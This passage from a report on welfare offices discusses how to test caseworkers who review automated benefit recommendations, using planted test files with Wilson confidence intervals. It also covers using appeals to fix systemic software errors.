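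The practice of planting errors to test reviewers comes from airport security. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures on how well they work. There seems to be no evidence on how well they work in welfare offices.

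A planted welfare file is harder to make than a planted picture. The applicant must be fictional so that no real person's payment is stopped, and someone must supply a payslip if the caseworker asks the employer for one. Staff should know that some files are planted, but not which ones. Planted files can contain only the mistakes that the office has thought of.

### What 200 test files can show

Suppose the housing office plants 200 test files over several months. The recommendation is wrong in 100 of them and right in the other 100. Caseworkers correct 40 of the wrong recommendations and overturn 5 of the right ones.

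| | Result | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| False alarm rate | 5 of 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |

The ranges come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of files and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

These ranges are wide, but they are narrow enough to show that reviewing the flags is worthwhile, even if the caseworkers are worse than they seem. In the month when auditors checked everything, 95 of the 135 flags were wrong. At the unfavourable ends of both ranges, caseworkers would spare 29 honest households a hold and let through between 4 and 5 households with undeclared income. Under the manager's cut-off, a missed household counts as 5.7 times as bad as a wrong hold, so missing these households would do as much harm as about 26 wrong holds, fewer than the 29 avoided.

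The test does not settle whether caseworkers should also review the 865 unflagged applications, 10 of which contained undeclared income. On the central estimates, reviewing them would do more harm than good. But at the favourable ends of the ranges, caseworkers would find 5 of the 10 households, enough to justify 28 wrong holds, and would wrongly hold only 18 payments. If a test of 800 files found the same rates, the ranges would be about half as wide, and review would do slightly more harm than good even at the favourable ends.

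The office could instead have second officials re-decide 200 real files. This works well for flagged files, because about 140 of 200 randomly sampled flags would be wrong. In a sample of unflagged files, only about two recommendations would be wrong, and if caseworkers had corrected one of them, the range for the hit rate would be 9% to 91%. Planted files are therefore better for measuring how reviewers handle rare errors, but real files can reveal errors that nobody expected.

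Re-deciding 200 files at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours, or four weeks of one official's time. The officials who re-decide the files also make mistakes, so a third official should settle disagreements without knowing who made which decision.

The results measure the office's performance and are too imprecise to judge individual caseworkers. Someone who corrects four of the ten planted errors they review could plausibly have a true correction rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. A supervisor who disciplined the lowest scorers would mostly be punishing them for bad luck, and would create another crumple zone. If nearly everyone misses the double wage entry, the supervisor should change the screen.

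### Appeals that correct the system

An appeal usually corrects one decision and leaves its cause in place. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could raise the hours case by case, but it would be better for someone with more authority to correct the software. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight, which stops a single bad result.

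For this to work, the appeals officer has to record why a decision was wrong, and somebody has to be responsible for fixing the problem. A note such as "Employer reported March wages twice" could lead to an automatic check for identical entries, while "appeal allowed" is no use to the data scientist. The office should also invite feedback from people who do not appeal, because they may have noticed the same error without knowing how to challenge it.

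The hearing must be independent of the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that American hearing officers often defer to the algorithm or have no other criteria left to apply. A failed appeal is then no evidence that the original decision was right, and it may make a bad rule look sound.

None of these studies measures how many later errors such a system prevents, but an office could count repeat appeals before and after each correction. It should also search its files for people with the same problem. After finding the double entry in Brandt's wages, the appeals officer could ask the hotel whether it had reported any other workers' March wages twice. The office could then release any other wrong holds without waiting for those workers to appeal.
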